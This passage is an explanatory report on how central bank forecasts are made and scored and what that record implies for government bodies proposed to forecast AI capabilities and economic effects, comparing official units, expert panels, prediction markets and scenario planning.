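# What government AI forecasting units can learn from central bank forecast track records

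## How official and private forecasts are made and compared

A central bank is the public body that sets a country's short-term interest rates and, in most rich countries, is responsible for keeping inflation low. Central banks have forecast the economy for decades. Staff economists usually make the forecasts, which go to the officials who vote on interest rates. Private firms forecast the same quantities over the same periods, and economists have compared the two sets of forecasts many times.

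Governments are setting up bodies to predict what artificial intelligence will be able to do, what harm it might cause and how it will affect jobs and growth. This report calls any such body an AI forecasting unit, whatever its official name. These units are too new for their own record to show whether they give policymakers information that private forecasters and markets do not. Central banks are a useful comparison because central banking is one of the few fields in which a government has paid for its own forecasts for half a century while private firms sold theirs.

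### Why a central bank forecasts

Interest rates affect inflation slowly. When a central bank raises its rate, commercial banks charge more for loans, and over the following months households and firms borrow and spend less. Sellers start to raise prices more slowly only after that. The economist Milton Friedman spoke of "long and variable" lags, and AIER, a US think tank, says the delay is often a year or more. Because a rate change today affects next year's inflation, the committee that sets the rate needs an estimate of what that inflation would be.

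Binder and Sekkel (2023), in *Central Bank Forecasting*, a survey of four major central banks, quote a former president of Germany's Bundesbank on the point: because of the lags, central banks "cannot influence current inflation and output". He gave a second reason too. A published forecast steadies what firms and households expect, which makes inflation easier to control. (It also means that a forecast can change the thing it predicts.)

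Statistical agencies publish output figures weeks or months late and then revise them, so forecasters begin with a nowcast, an estimate of current conditions made before the data are available. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, calls this step crucial, because every later number in the forecast builds on it.

### The Federal Reserve's staff forecast

Researchers have studied the forecast by the staff of the Federal Reserve Board, the governing body of the US central bank, far more than any other official forecast. The staff write it for the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates and whose meetings are attended by the Board's seven governors and the presidents of the twelve regional Reserve Banks. The committee meets eight times a year, though only seven of its eight meetings in 2027 will end with a decision on rates, according to EconoTimes'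 *Fed Moves Its Final Scheduled 2027 Rate Decision to November*.

From 1964 to 2010 the staff's document was called the Greenbook, after its green cover. The Federal Reserve's *Transcripts and other historical materials*, an official guide to the archive, describes its history. It began as a paper of about 50 pages, which committee members received about six days before they met. In 1974 the Board split it into two parts, the first containing the forecast and the second a detailed account of recent developments. The second part had grown to around 100 pages by 2002. In June 2010 the Board merged the Greenbook with the Bluebook, a separate paper on the options for interest rates, to form the Tealbook, which is still in use.

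The forecast gives quarterly numbers and the reasoning behind them. *The Accuracy of Forecasts Prepared for the Federal Open Market Committee* (Chang and Hanson, 2015) evaluates the staff's forecasts of ten variables: consumption, business investment, housing investment, government spending, exports, imports, inventories, gross domestic product (GDP, the total output of the economy), inflation and unemployment. The Tealbook also contains scenarios, which describe possible futures, usually without probabilities, so that officials can test their plans against them. In January 2025, when a reporter asked Jay Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, whether the bank was modelling the effects of mass deportations, he brought up the Tealbook in his answer, according to Marketplace's *The Fed's Tealbook ponders alternate economic scenarios* (2025).

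Around a hundred economists, research assistants and other staff work on the Federal Reserve Board's forecasts before a meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), according to Chang and Hanson, as reported in Central Banking's *FOMC forecasts perform better in short- than long-term, Fed paper finds*. The staff follow thousands of data series, run several models of the economy and adjust the results by judgement. For a 2002 study, the economist Christopher Sims interviewed staff and policymakers at the Federal Reserve and three European central banks. He found that each bank had one main model, plus specialists in particular sectors who supplied what the banks called "subjective" forecasts. The Board's staff also forecast between meetings. *Raiders of the Lost High-Frequency Forecasts* (Chang and Levinson, 2020) assembles a set of their growth and inflation forecasts at roughly weekly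 intervals.

The Federal Reserve Board staff's forecasts stay confidential for about five years, so in late 2026 the newest ones available for scoring date from about 2021. The original files were labelled "Restricted FR", according to the Philadelphia Fed's *PDF Data Set from the Board of Governors*, and the Philadelphia Fed now publishes them in a form that researchers can use. The delay also allows a clean test of whether the staff had something that private forecasters lacked. Private forecasters could not copy numbers they had not seen, so the staff had such an advantage if its numbers would have improved theirs. The confidentiality is not complete, because Ericsson, an economist on the Board's own staff, showed that a careful reader of the committee's published minutes can infer the staff's forecast of GDP growth years before its release.

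When newspapers write of "the Fed forecast," they often mean the median of the projections that members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) publish four times a year, not the staff forecast, as Brookings' *The Fed staff forecast vs. the median FOMC forecast* points out. Other central banks divide the work differently, which determines whose skill researchers can measure. The Bank of England publishes the view of its Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), the officials who set UK rates, and releases no separate staff forecast. The European Central Bank's staff publish a forecast that its governing council does not endorse, and the council makes none of its own. A finding about "central bank forecasts" in several countries may therefore mix forecasts by staff economists with forecasts by the officials they advise.

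### The private forecasts

Researchers usually compare the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts with two regular surveys of private US forecasters. Blue Chip Economic Indicators polls economists at about fifty banks, corporations and consulting firms. The Survey of Professional Forecasters began under the American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, itself part of the Federal Reserve, now runs it. Romer and Romer's *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (1996), which began much of this literature, used both surveys and added forecasts from a single commercial firm, Data Resources, Inc. (DRI). The table gives the details for inflation forecasts as of 1996.

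| Forecast | Source | Timing | Reach | First year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenbook | Federal Reserve Board staff | Before each FOMC meeting | Usually 5 or 6 quarters | 1965 |
| Blue Chip | About 50 firms | Monthly, around the 5th | 6 or 7 quarters | 1980 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | Panel of commercial forecasters | Quarterly, late in the second month | 4 quarters | 1968 |
| DRI | One firm | Up to three times a quarter | Usually 7 quarters | 1970 |

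Romer and Romer chose commercial forecasts because the people who sell them have a financial incentive to be accurate. Other economists had objected that a firm might bias its published forecast to please a client or to stand out from competitors. Romer and Romer replied that in simple models of this behaviour the biases cancel out in the median of many forecasts, and that large investors would be unlikely to keep paying for forecasts they knew to be biased.

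Differences in timing complicate these comparisons. The staff could finish a Greenbook on almost any date in the month, while Blue Chip polls its panel around the fifth. If the staff finish on the 25th, they may have seen an inflation figure released after the poll, and that extra information can be mistaken for greater skill. When a month had more than one Greenbook, Romer and Romer used the earlier or the later one depending on the test. Some of this problem remains in every study because quarterly and monthly surveys never line up perfectly with committee meetings.

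### How economists score a forecast

Scoring begins with the error, which is the outcome minus the forecast:

$$e_t = y_t - f_t$$

Here $y_t$ is what happened in period $t$ and $f_t$ is what the forecaster predicted. A positive error means that the forecast was too low. Evaluators must choose which release to use for $y_t$, because statistical agencies revise their figures. A forecast of GDP growth that looked poor against the first release may look good against the third. Coroneo notes that this is much less of a problem for inflation.

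**Mean squared error** is the average of the squared errors over $n$ forecasts, and lower is better:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} (y_t - f_t)^2$$

A hypothetical forecaster predicts inflation of 2, 2.5, 3 and 2.5 percent in four successive years, and actual inflation is 3, 2.5, 5 and 3.5 percent. The errors are 1, 0, 2 and 1 percentage points. Their squares are 1, 0, 4 and 1, and the average of these, the mean squared error, is 1.5. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so the single two-point error adds as much to the total as four one-point errors would. Many studies report the square root instead, about 1.2 in this case, because it is in percentage points.

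**Bias** is a lean to one side, which the average error measures:

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t$$

The hypothetical forecaster's average error, or bias, is 1, so the forecasts were one point too low on average. Mean squared error equals the square of the bias plus the variance of the errors (their spread around their own average). Here, that is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Correcting the bias by adding a point to each forecast would have cut the mean squared error to 0.5.

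The standard test for bias, introduced by Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz in 1969, fits the line $y_t = a + b f_t + u_t$ to the record, where $y_t$ is the outcome, $f_t$ is the forecast and $u_t$ is what the line leaves unexplained, and checks whether $a$ is close to 0 and $b$ close to 1. A long record can pass this test despite long periods of bias, because ten years of forecasts that were too low and ten that were too high can cancel out. Binder and Sekkel cite the Greenbook's inflation forecasts for the 1970s and 1980s as an example.

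Forecast bias may also be deliberate. Squared error penalizes a forecast that is a point too high as much as one that is a point too low, but officials may not consider the two errors equally bad. Binder and Sekkel review evidence that since the early 1980s the Federal Reserve has treated inflation above its target as worse than inflation below it, and a forecaster who shares that view will err on the high side on purpose. An AI forecasting unit that feared missing a dangerous capability more than raising a false alarm would have the same motive to forecast high, and its record would show a bias that its staff did not regard as a mistake.

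**Efficiency** means that nobody could have predicted the errors from what was known when the forecaster made the forecast. To test it, economists take some fact $x_t$ that was available at the time and see whether it helps to predict the error that followed:

$$e_{t+1} = \alpha + \beta x_t + u_{t+1}$$

For an efficient forecast, both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are zero, whatever $x_t$ is. Suppose a second invented forecaster makes errors of 1, −1, 1 and −1. The errors average zero, so there is no bias, and the mean squared error is 1, lower than the first forecaster's 1.5. But each error is the previous one with its sign reversed, so $\beta$ is −1 when $x_t$ is the previous error. A reader who noticed the pattern could have corrected every forecast after the first. Four years would be weak evidence of such a pattern, though, because four tosses of a fair coin alternate perfectly one time in eight.

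Definitions of forecast efficiency differ in how much information the forecaster must use. The weak form requires only that a forecast make full use of the past movements of the variable it predicts. A stricter form requires that no publicly available data could have improved it. Chang and Levinson used the staff's own forecast revisions as $x_t$. If growth tends to exceed the staff's new forecast after they raise it, they were adjusting too slowly and could have used the revision itself to improve the forecast.

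**The Brier score** applies the same idea to events that either happen or do not. The forecaster gives a probability $p_i$ to each event, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - o_i)^2$$

Many questions about AI have this form, such as whether any model will pass a given test by a given date. Suppose a forecaster gives four such events probabilities of 90, 70, 20 and 40 percent, and all but the third occur. The squared gaps are 0.01, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.36, and their average, the forecaster's score, is 0.125. A person who answered 50 percent every time would score 0.25. Forecasters get the lowest expected score by reporting the probability they believe, because someone who believes an event has probability $q$ but announces $p$ expects a score of $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which is smallest when $p = q$.

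The Brier score also makes forecasters of rare events look good. If one event in fifty occurs, a forecaster who says 2 percent every time will score about 0.02 without any ability to tell one case from another. Mean squared error has a similar weakness, because a calm decade lowers everyone's errors. Scores therefore mean little unless they are compared with another forecaster's scores on the same questions. Where there is no other forecaster, researchers use a mechanical rule for comparison. Chang and Hanson compare the Greenbook with three such rules, the simplest being the random walk, which predicts that the next value will equal the latest one. Coroneo reports that no single method consistently beats such naive forecasts over long periods.

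These measures cannot score scenarios, which carry no probabilities. The Bank of England has long published fan charts, which show the probabilities it assigns to a range of possible inflation rates. A researcher can use them to find the stated chance that inflation will exceed, say, 3 percent. In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting and advised it to replace the charts with scenarios. Coroneo would keep both. Dropping the charts would be a loss for anyone who wants to check officials' probabilities afterwards.

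### Whether the staff are better, and whether they add anything

People often confuse two questions about staff and private forecasts: which had the lower mean squared error, and whether the staff's number would improve an estimate based on the private forecasts. The second question is the one that concerns an official who already has the private forecasts. Romer and Romer wrote that they had no interest in who was the better forecaster overall, and asked whether commercial forecasters would have done better had they known the Federal Reserve's forecast. If so, the staff have an information advantage, meaning their predictions are useful even to someone who already has another forecaster's.

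One regression, which is a way of finding the weights that best fit past data, tests for this:

$$\text{outcome} = a + b \times \text{staff forecast} + c \times \text{private forecast} + \text{error}$$

The coefficient $b$ measures how much the outcome tends to move with the staff forecast when the private forecast stays the same, and $c$ measures the same for the private forecast when the staff forecast stays the same. If both are above zero, the best prediction combines the two forecasts. If either coefficient is zero, its forecast adds nothing to the other, and statisticians say that the other forecast "encompasses" it. Coroneo lists tests of encompassing separately from tests of equal accuracy, such as the one Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995.

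Romer and Romer ran a version of this in which $b$ and $c$ add up to 1. They took the private forecasters' errors and regressed them on the gap between the two forecasts:

$$\text{outcome} - \text{private} = a + b \times (\text{staff} - \text{private}) + \text{error}$$

Moving the private forecast to the right-hand side gives the earlier equation, with $c = 1 - b$. If the private forecast of inflation is 3 percent and the staff's is 4, inflation will on average be 3 percent when $b$ is 0, 3.5 percent when $b$ is 0.5, and 4 percent when $b$ is 1, so in the last case the private forecast adds nothing to the staff's. Romer and Romer's estimates of $b$ for inflation were mostly 1 or a little higher, though later studies with newer data have found a smaller staff advantage or none.

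Such regressions rest on less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. An unexpected oil shock throws off every forecast already made for the following year, so four or five large errors in a row may come from a single surprise. Romer and Romer widened their margins of uncertainty to allow for this, with larger adjustments for longer-range forecasts.

Why can a less accurate forecaster still help? An invented example shows the arithmetic. A private panel and a government unit forecast the same quantity, and neither is biased, so for each of them the mean squared error is simply the variance of the errors. The panel's variance is 4 and the unit's is 5. The unit is the worse forecaster. Their errors have a correlation of 0.5, which means that the two often miss in the same direction but by no means always. A policymaker who takes the plain average of the two forecasts faces errors with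 this variance:

$$\frac{4 + 5 + 2 \times 0.5 \times \sqrt{4} \times \sqrt{5}}{4} \approx 3.37$$

The plain average's error variance is about 16 percent below the panel's 4. When the panel is too high and the unit too low, averaging cancels part of both errors. The best possible weights, 0.61 on the panel and 0.39 on the unit, reduce the variance to 3.31, hardly better than the plain average. In practice, forecasters have to estimate the best weights from a short record, and Coroneo reports that simple averages are difficult to beat. Given enough data, Romer and Romer's regression would put $b$ at 0.39 for this unit, well above zero, even though the unit is less accurate than the panel.

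Under the same assumptions, if the unit were truly the more accurate of the two, its weight in the best combination of their forecasts would always be more than half, so it would always add something.

In the example, the benefit of averaging the two forecasts depends on the correlation between their errors. If the errors were uncorrelated, the plain average would have an error variance of 2.25. At a correlation of about 0.78, the average is no better than the panel alone, and at about 0.89 the best weight on the unit's forecast falls to zero. A unit whose staff read the same public test results and company announcements as the private panel would tend to make the panel's mistakes, and the correlation could get that high even if the unit forecast well.

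## Three views of whether governments should forecast AI

So far governments have asked their AI bodies for tests, scenarios and reports, but for almost no forecasts that could be scored as Romer and Romer scored the Greenbook. People disagree about whether that is a mistake. Some want governments to employ their own AI forecasters. Others think that expert panels, crowds and betting markets already do the job, or could do it for less money. Still others doubt that anyone can forecast AI well enough for governments to base plans on it, and want them to prepare for several futures and watch for signs of which one is arriving.

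### What the existing bodies must produce

The British government has published the fullest account of possible AI futures, *AI Scenarios 2030*. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote it with the AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the government, and the technology ministry. The report, published on 15 June 2026, updates scenarios that the office drew up in 2023 and published in 2025.

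There are five scenarios. In "Slow Burn", AI progress slows and causes less disruption than people expected. Progress also slows in "Open Frontier", but widely available models still do a lot of damage and displace many workers. In both "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", AI comes to match most people at most cognitive tasks. "Augmented Growth" leads to an economic boom with many new kinds of job, while "Transformation Economy" leads to widespread job losses, with most of the profits going overseas. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and systems that do not act as their makers intended pose severe risks.

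None of these futures has a probability because of how GO-Science chose them. In 2023 the team picked five factors that were both important and uncertain, such as how fast capabilities would grow, and gave each one two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations. The team discarded the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition keeps the method and adds a sixth factor by separating job losses from the spread of AI use. No one voted on which futures were most likely, so the five are not necessarily equally probable.

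GO-Science says that estimating likelihoods was outside the project's scope. Adding probabilities afterwards would be awkward because the scenarios overlap. The office expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios or move from one to another, so nobody could say clearly which one had happened. The scenarios also leave out anything the UK government might do, so that departments can test their policies against them.

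The document does contain some forecasts, expressed in words rather than numbers. GO-Science says that AI systems will "likely" work more autonomously by 2030, that a few large companies will probably keep their dominance at the frontier, and that AI is on course to become the main source of the UK's continued productivity growth. An evaluator could check all three in 2031. But "likely" could mean 60 percent or 95 percent, and a forecast that doesn't specify the probability is hard to prove wrong.

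In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and got its present mandate in June 2025. It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. President Trump has been trying to rebrand AI as "super intelligence", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six tasks for its staff: develop security guidelines, run voluntary tests with AI companies, compare American systems with those of rival countries, search foreign models for hidden vulnerabilities, coordinate with other agencies and represent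 US interests abroad. Forecasting is not among them, and the closest task, the comparison with rival countries, is a nowcast, meaning an estimate of the present.

CAISI has published some of its test results, including an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. The following month, newspapers reported that the administration had told it to stop. Senator Budd, a Republican, responded in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) by asking two White House officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". On 2 June, Trump had ordered the Treasury and two security agencies to set up a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. CAISI's publishing did not end entirely. NIST now lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. CAISI's two newest documents are guidance. One covers NIST's recommended practices for handling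 incidents while training and testing AI. The other, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is a draft on measuring how much AI help improves what people can do, and is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

CAISI has a small budget and staff. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts its funding for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan that covers two years. The president has requested $27 million for 2027. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee in January 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. Another think tank estimates that CAISI has 20 to 30 people for all six of its tasks, while about a hundred work on the Federal Reserve Board's forecast alone.

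The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee has the mandate closest to forecasting. Congress created it in the annual defence act for 2026, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the text as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair the committee. Its members must analyse "the forecasted trajectory" of technologies that could lead to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can). They must do this "across multiple time horizons" and also assess where rival countries are heading. Congress did not say who should make the forecasts, and it did not ask for probabilities. The committee's report is due on 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. The committee expires on 31 December 2027.

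Nobody outside the Pentagon seems to know how far the work has got. In *The NDAA*, a legal commentary, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found no public sign by 30 June that the committee existed, although Congress had set a deadline of 1 April. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, and they calculate that it may meet only three or four times before the report is due. They also suggest that its very senior members may be tempted to delegate the work. In March, Senator Banks's office (2026) published a letter to the defence secretary about the committee. The Pentagon's chief AI office, whose head sits on the committee, has since become the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that experts want it to tell the public more.

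Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh has a Productivity and Jobs Task Force to "assess the economic impact of new general-purpose technologies, including artificial intelligence", according to the Federal Reserve's official page, *Productivity and Jobs* (2026). The task force's three leaders all have ties to companies that build or fund AI: the investor Marc Andreessen, the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who is on leave at Anthropic, and Asha Sharma of Microsoft. The page, last updated on 9 July 2026, lists no report or deadline.

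On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), it has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027, one day after the Pentagon's.

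| Body | Task | Due | Public so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science (UK) | Scenarios for 2030 | Finished | Five scenarios |
| CAISI (US Commerce Department) | Model tests and standards | Continuous | Tests of Chinese models, guidance |
| AI Futures Steering Committee (Pentagon) | AI policy, analysis of AI's trajectory | 31 January 2027 | Nothing by 30 June 2026 |
| Productivity and Jobs Task Force (Federal Reserve) | Assessment of AI's economic impact | No date given | Mandate and leaders |
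| Super Intelligence Force (White House) | Report on risks and opportunities | About 1 February 2027 | Some of its members |

None of the five has published a probability that a specific AI development will happen by a specific date, and none has instructions to. A strict reader might say that no AI forecasting unit exists yet, though these bodies could become one.

Some official numbers already depend on assumptions about AI. Federal Reserve staff, for example, cannot forecast growth without assuming something about data-centre construction and productivity. But an error in their growth forecast could have many causes besides its AI assumptions, and outsiders will not see the forecasts made in 2026 until about 2031.

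### The case for government forecasters

IFP bases its argument on a recent surprise, when AI's ability to carry out large cyberattacks on its own jumped with the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to IFP, the White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the agency that defends America's critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos.

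IFP's explanation is "a significant information asymmetry between industry and government". AI companies compete, so they keep much of what they know about their best models secret. What they make public circulates among specialists and seldom reaches officials. Briefings are rare and tend to be "high-level and sanitized". IFP therefore wants a team of experts inside government to produce "answers the market won't". It thinks CAISI could be that team for $84 million a year, or do a bare minimum for $26 million. The $84 million would include $13.7 million for watching the field and running tests, and $24.6 million for developing tests and standards.

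This argument mixes two problems. If companies have secrets that matter, a government team with access to them could have information that no outside forecaster has. The team could also help by reading what specialists have already published, if officials are failing to do so. IFP's own example is mostly of the second kind. IFP says the surprise came "despite over a year of warning" that such capabilities were close, so a forecast existed and nobody in government acted on it.

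The same thing happens with the argument in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. The institute points to the shortage of electricity for data centres. Developers had known since about 2020 that language models improve predictably as the computing power used to train them grows. More computing needs more electricity, and the institute says that anyone who extended the trend could have seen the shortage coming by 2022, early enough to change the rules that slow the building of power plants.

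The institute's evidence that the shortage was predictable consists of published research, much of it by Epoch AI, a private group that tracks trends in AI, so outside forecasters already had the information. If a government office had spent 2022 copying Epoch AI's graphs into memos, its forecasts would have received a weight of zero in Romer and Romer's regression. The office might still have been worth its budget if no official was reading Epoch AI. Economists who compare the Federal Reserve's staff with Blue Chip can assume that the committee has seen the private forecasts. In AI policy that is doubtful, so a unit could be useful to officials without knowing anything that outsiders do not.

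The institute also wants such an office to have private information. It proposes turning CAISI into a "frontier analysis unit" and giving CAISI as a whole $50 to $100 million a year. AI companies could voluntarily send the unit confidential reports on where the technology was going. The unit would help set US intelligence priorities on foreign AI projects and send senior officials a quarterly report with a classified annex. This arrangement is much like the Greenbook, except that the unit would not have to make numerical forecasts and keep them for scoring.

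The energy shortage example also favours straight-line extrapolation. GO-Science cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, of the longest software tasks that the best models can complete about half the time. The length of these tasks, measured by how long they take a person, rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. Four more years at that pace would bring it to around 600,000 hours, or 300 years of full-time work for one person, and it is hard to say what such a task would be. The straight line may be a good forecast for the next six months, but a forecaster looking to 2030 has to judge when it will bend, which the line cannot show.

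Staffing is another problem. By the institute's figures, ordinary federal salaries stop at $195,200 and the top of the executive scale is $250,600, while the median software engineer in the AI industry earns more than $500,000. The institute proposes special hiring powers and short tours of duty for people from industry. Central banks also compete with Wall Street for staff, but economists who join the Federal Reserve do not usually take a pay cut of more than half during a boom.

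### The case for panels, crowds and markets

*Collaborative Intelligence*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, makes a detailed proposal for crowd forecasting in government. The Federation, a science policy think tank, wrote it for the administration that took office in 2025. The memo concerns the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American spy agencies, and the questions those agencies deal with, such as wars and foreign governments. It is not about AI, but the method would also apply to AI questions.

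In crowd forecasting, many people give a probability for the same event and an organiser combines the answers. FAS calls the combined forecast "more accurate than any individual forecaster". Some of the errors cancel, as they do when a panel's forecast is averaged with a unit's. IARPA, an intelligence research agency, has tested crowd forecasting for years in two large programmes, one of them a forecasting tournament. Its early competitions also showed that basic training in avoiding common reasoning errors improved people's forecasts, on top of the gain from averaging.

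FAS quotes Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, on the value of better forecasting. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost trillions of dollars, and he estimates that forecasting the results of strategies even one percentage point more accurately would be worth tens of billions. One percent of several trillion is tens of billions, but a better forecast saves money only when it changes someone's decision, and Matheny's estimate doesn't account for that.

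The intelligence programmes struggled most to get anyone to use their forecasts. FAS blames the failure to bring probabilities into intelligence analysis largely on "internal politics". It also says that IARPA's organisers needed many questions that were quick to write and easy to settle, and got them "at the expense of policy relevance". Forecasters can earn a good Brier score by predicting the date of an election in a country that no policymaker is worried about. FAS proposes that the officials who will use the forecasts help write the questions, and that a research centre with experience of crowd forecasting run the programme. The numbers would go into regular intelligence briefings, and somebody would check later whether they had affected any decisions.

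FAS presents its proposal as "a complement, not a substitute" for ordinary analysis. Its crowd would also include people inside government, since each agency would contribute estimates based on its own intelligence. The proposal would therefore partly pool what officials already know, which makes it a weak argument against having official analysts.

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, one dollar if a particular event happens. If the contract costs 30 cents, the price implies a probability of about 30 percent. A trader with good reason to think the event is more likely can profit by buying, which pushes the price up. The economist Robin Hanson, the idea's best-known advocate, would even use such markets to choose between policies, with elected politicians deciding only which goals to pursue.

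If this worked for AI, it would undercut IFP's main point. An engineer who knew that an unreleased model had passed some test could profit by trading on it, and the price would move. Officials would then not need to hire testers to learn something the company had kept private, though the engineer's employer would presumably object to the trading. Distant questions also attract little trading, because someone who bets correctly on a question about 2035 has to tie up money until then to be paid. Many of the AI questions that worry governments are distant.

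Expert panels do not need anyone to tie up money, and a large one on AI already exists. The Forecasting Research Institute, a private organisation, has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since mid-2025. Every month it surveys several hundred experts, along with professional forecasters and members of the public, and publishes their probabilities, their ranges for uncertain quantities and their reasons. Officials can already find AI forecasts there that can be scored later, which none of the five government bodies provides.

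LEAP is privately funded, and its funding is due to end in 2028. This weakens the argument that outsiders will forecast AI without prompting from government. Blue Chip has lasted because firms buy it, but the Survey of Professional Forecasters now depends on the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia to run it, and LEAP may eventually need a public sponsor too. Sponsoring LEAP would probably cost much less than a testing centre with its own engineers and computing power, but this is a guess, because FAS does not give a cost for its own programme.

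### The case for scenarios and early detection

In *Productivity and Employment*, a Money and Banking essay, the economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz advise the Federal Reserve's task force to begin by admitting that "nobody can speak with authority" about how large AI's effect on the economy will be. They do not ask the task force to forecast that effect. They recommend that it set out several plausible paths for the economy, find the indicators that distinguish them, and work out how far the committee can trust its usual guides to policy in the meantime.

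Cecchetti and Schoenholtz take their paths from a survey by Karger and colleagues, who asked economists what would happen under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. AI remains an assistant in the slow case, while in the rapid one it does years of research in days and can work in any home or factory. The economists surveyed gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance. They expected productivity to be growing by 2 percent a year in 2050 under slow progress, 3 percent under moderate and 4 percent under rapid.

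The survey also gives a reason to doubt that forecasting AI capabilities would help an interest-rate committee much, at least over the next few years. The economists disagreed about how fast GDP would grow in 2030, but almost none of the variation in their forecasts came from disagreement about how capable AI would be. About 16 percent, some fifty times as much, came from disagreement about what a given level of capability would do to the economy. Telling every economist in the survey exactly how capable AI would be in 2030 would therefore barely bring their growth forecasts closer together. Capability forecasts could be more useful to officials who worry about cyberattacks or biological weapons, because for them the capability itself is the danger.

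The choice of indicators matters because the obvious ones are slow. The surveyed economists expected unemployment in 2030 to be much the same in every scenario, so a committee watching the unemployment rate would learn about AI very late. Two other measures differed sharply between scenarios: the share of working hours in which people use AI, and AI's share of electricity consumption. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that people used AI in 1.3 to 5.4 percent of working hours in late 2024, and experts expect that share to reach about 18 percent by 2030.

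An indicator works by changing the odds. Take the 14 percent chance of rapid progress, and suppose that in 2028 the share of hours comes out at a level three times as likely under rapid progress as under the other two scenarios together. The new probability is

$$\frac{3 \times 0.14}{3 \times 0.14 + 0.86} \approx 0.33$$

or one chance in three. The arithmetic needs two things that Cecchetti and Schoenholtz do not want the task force to make up for itself: a probability to start from, and an estimate of how likely each reading is under each scenario. Both are forecasts. They get them from Karger and colleagues' survey, and they point to LEAP, whose panel of experts Cecchetti himself belongs to, as a continuing source. An early-warning system of this kind seems to depend on somebody else's forecasting.

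They propose that the Federal Reserve name in advance the evidence that would shift the probabilities between scenarios, and report on it on a fixed schedule. Nobody does this now. Naming the evidence first would help because a committee that chooses its indicators after the data arrive can always find one that supports its view. They also want the Federal Reserve to publish the past errors in its estimates of things it cannot observe, such as how much the economy could produce without overheating. Those errors have tended to be in the same direction for as long as twelve years at a time.

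A quicker reading of AI's economic effects would help a central bank greatly because the right interest rate depends on whether AI is mainly adding to demand or to supply. Companies are currently spending heavily on data centres that do not yet produce much, which raises demand and pushes prices up. If AI later makes workers more productive, supply will grow and put downward pressure on prices. A central bank should usually restrain the extra demand but allow the growth in supply. If its officials mistake new supply for more demand, they will raise interest rates when they ought to cut them. If they count on productivity gains that never arrive, they will keep rates too low. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz advise the committee to move cautiously until the evidence shows which case it faces, and then to move fast.

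They concede that the decisive evidence is "years away". This is a problem for a policy of waiting to see, because early detection suits dangers that grow slowly compared with the time it takes to respond. A central bank can raise rates the month after it notices inflation, but a government that notices a shortage of electricity, or of people who can defend a power grid from AI-assisted hackers, may need years to do anything about it.

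GO-Science is more skeptical of probabilities. "Unlike risk, uncertainty cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities," it writes. It wants officials to use the scenarios to test whether a policy would work in futures that nobody expects, and to question assumptions that everyone in a department shares. GO-Science says departments have used the earlier set widely and that it is in regular demand. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz, by contrast, are willing to use other people's probabilities and want them revised.

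A civil servant with a fixed budget will find the British approach hard to use on its own. Retraining every office worker makes sense in the "Transformation Economy" scenario but wastes money in "Slow Burn". If retraining costs £1 billion and would save £5 billion in the bad case and nothing otherwise, it is worth adopting when the chance of the bad case is above 20 percent. If GO-Science will not give a probability, someone in the department will have to use a private estimate, which nobody will write down or score. Some policies do well in every scenario and need no probability, but these may be few because GO-Science chose its five scenarios to differ as much as possible.

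### Where the three views disagree about facts

Some of the disagreement is about what government is for, which evidence won't settle. But much of it depends on facts, and central banks' forecasting record is relevant to several of them.

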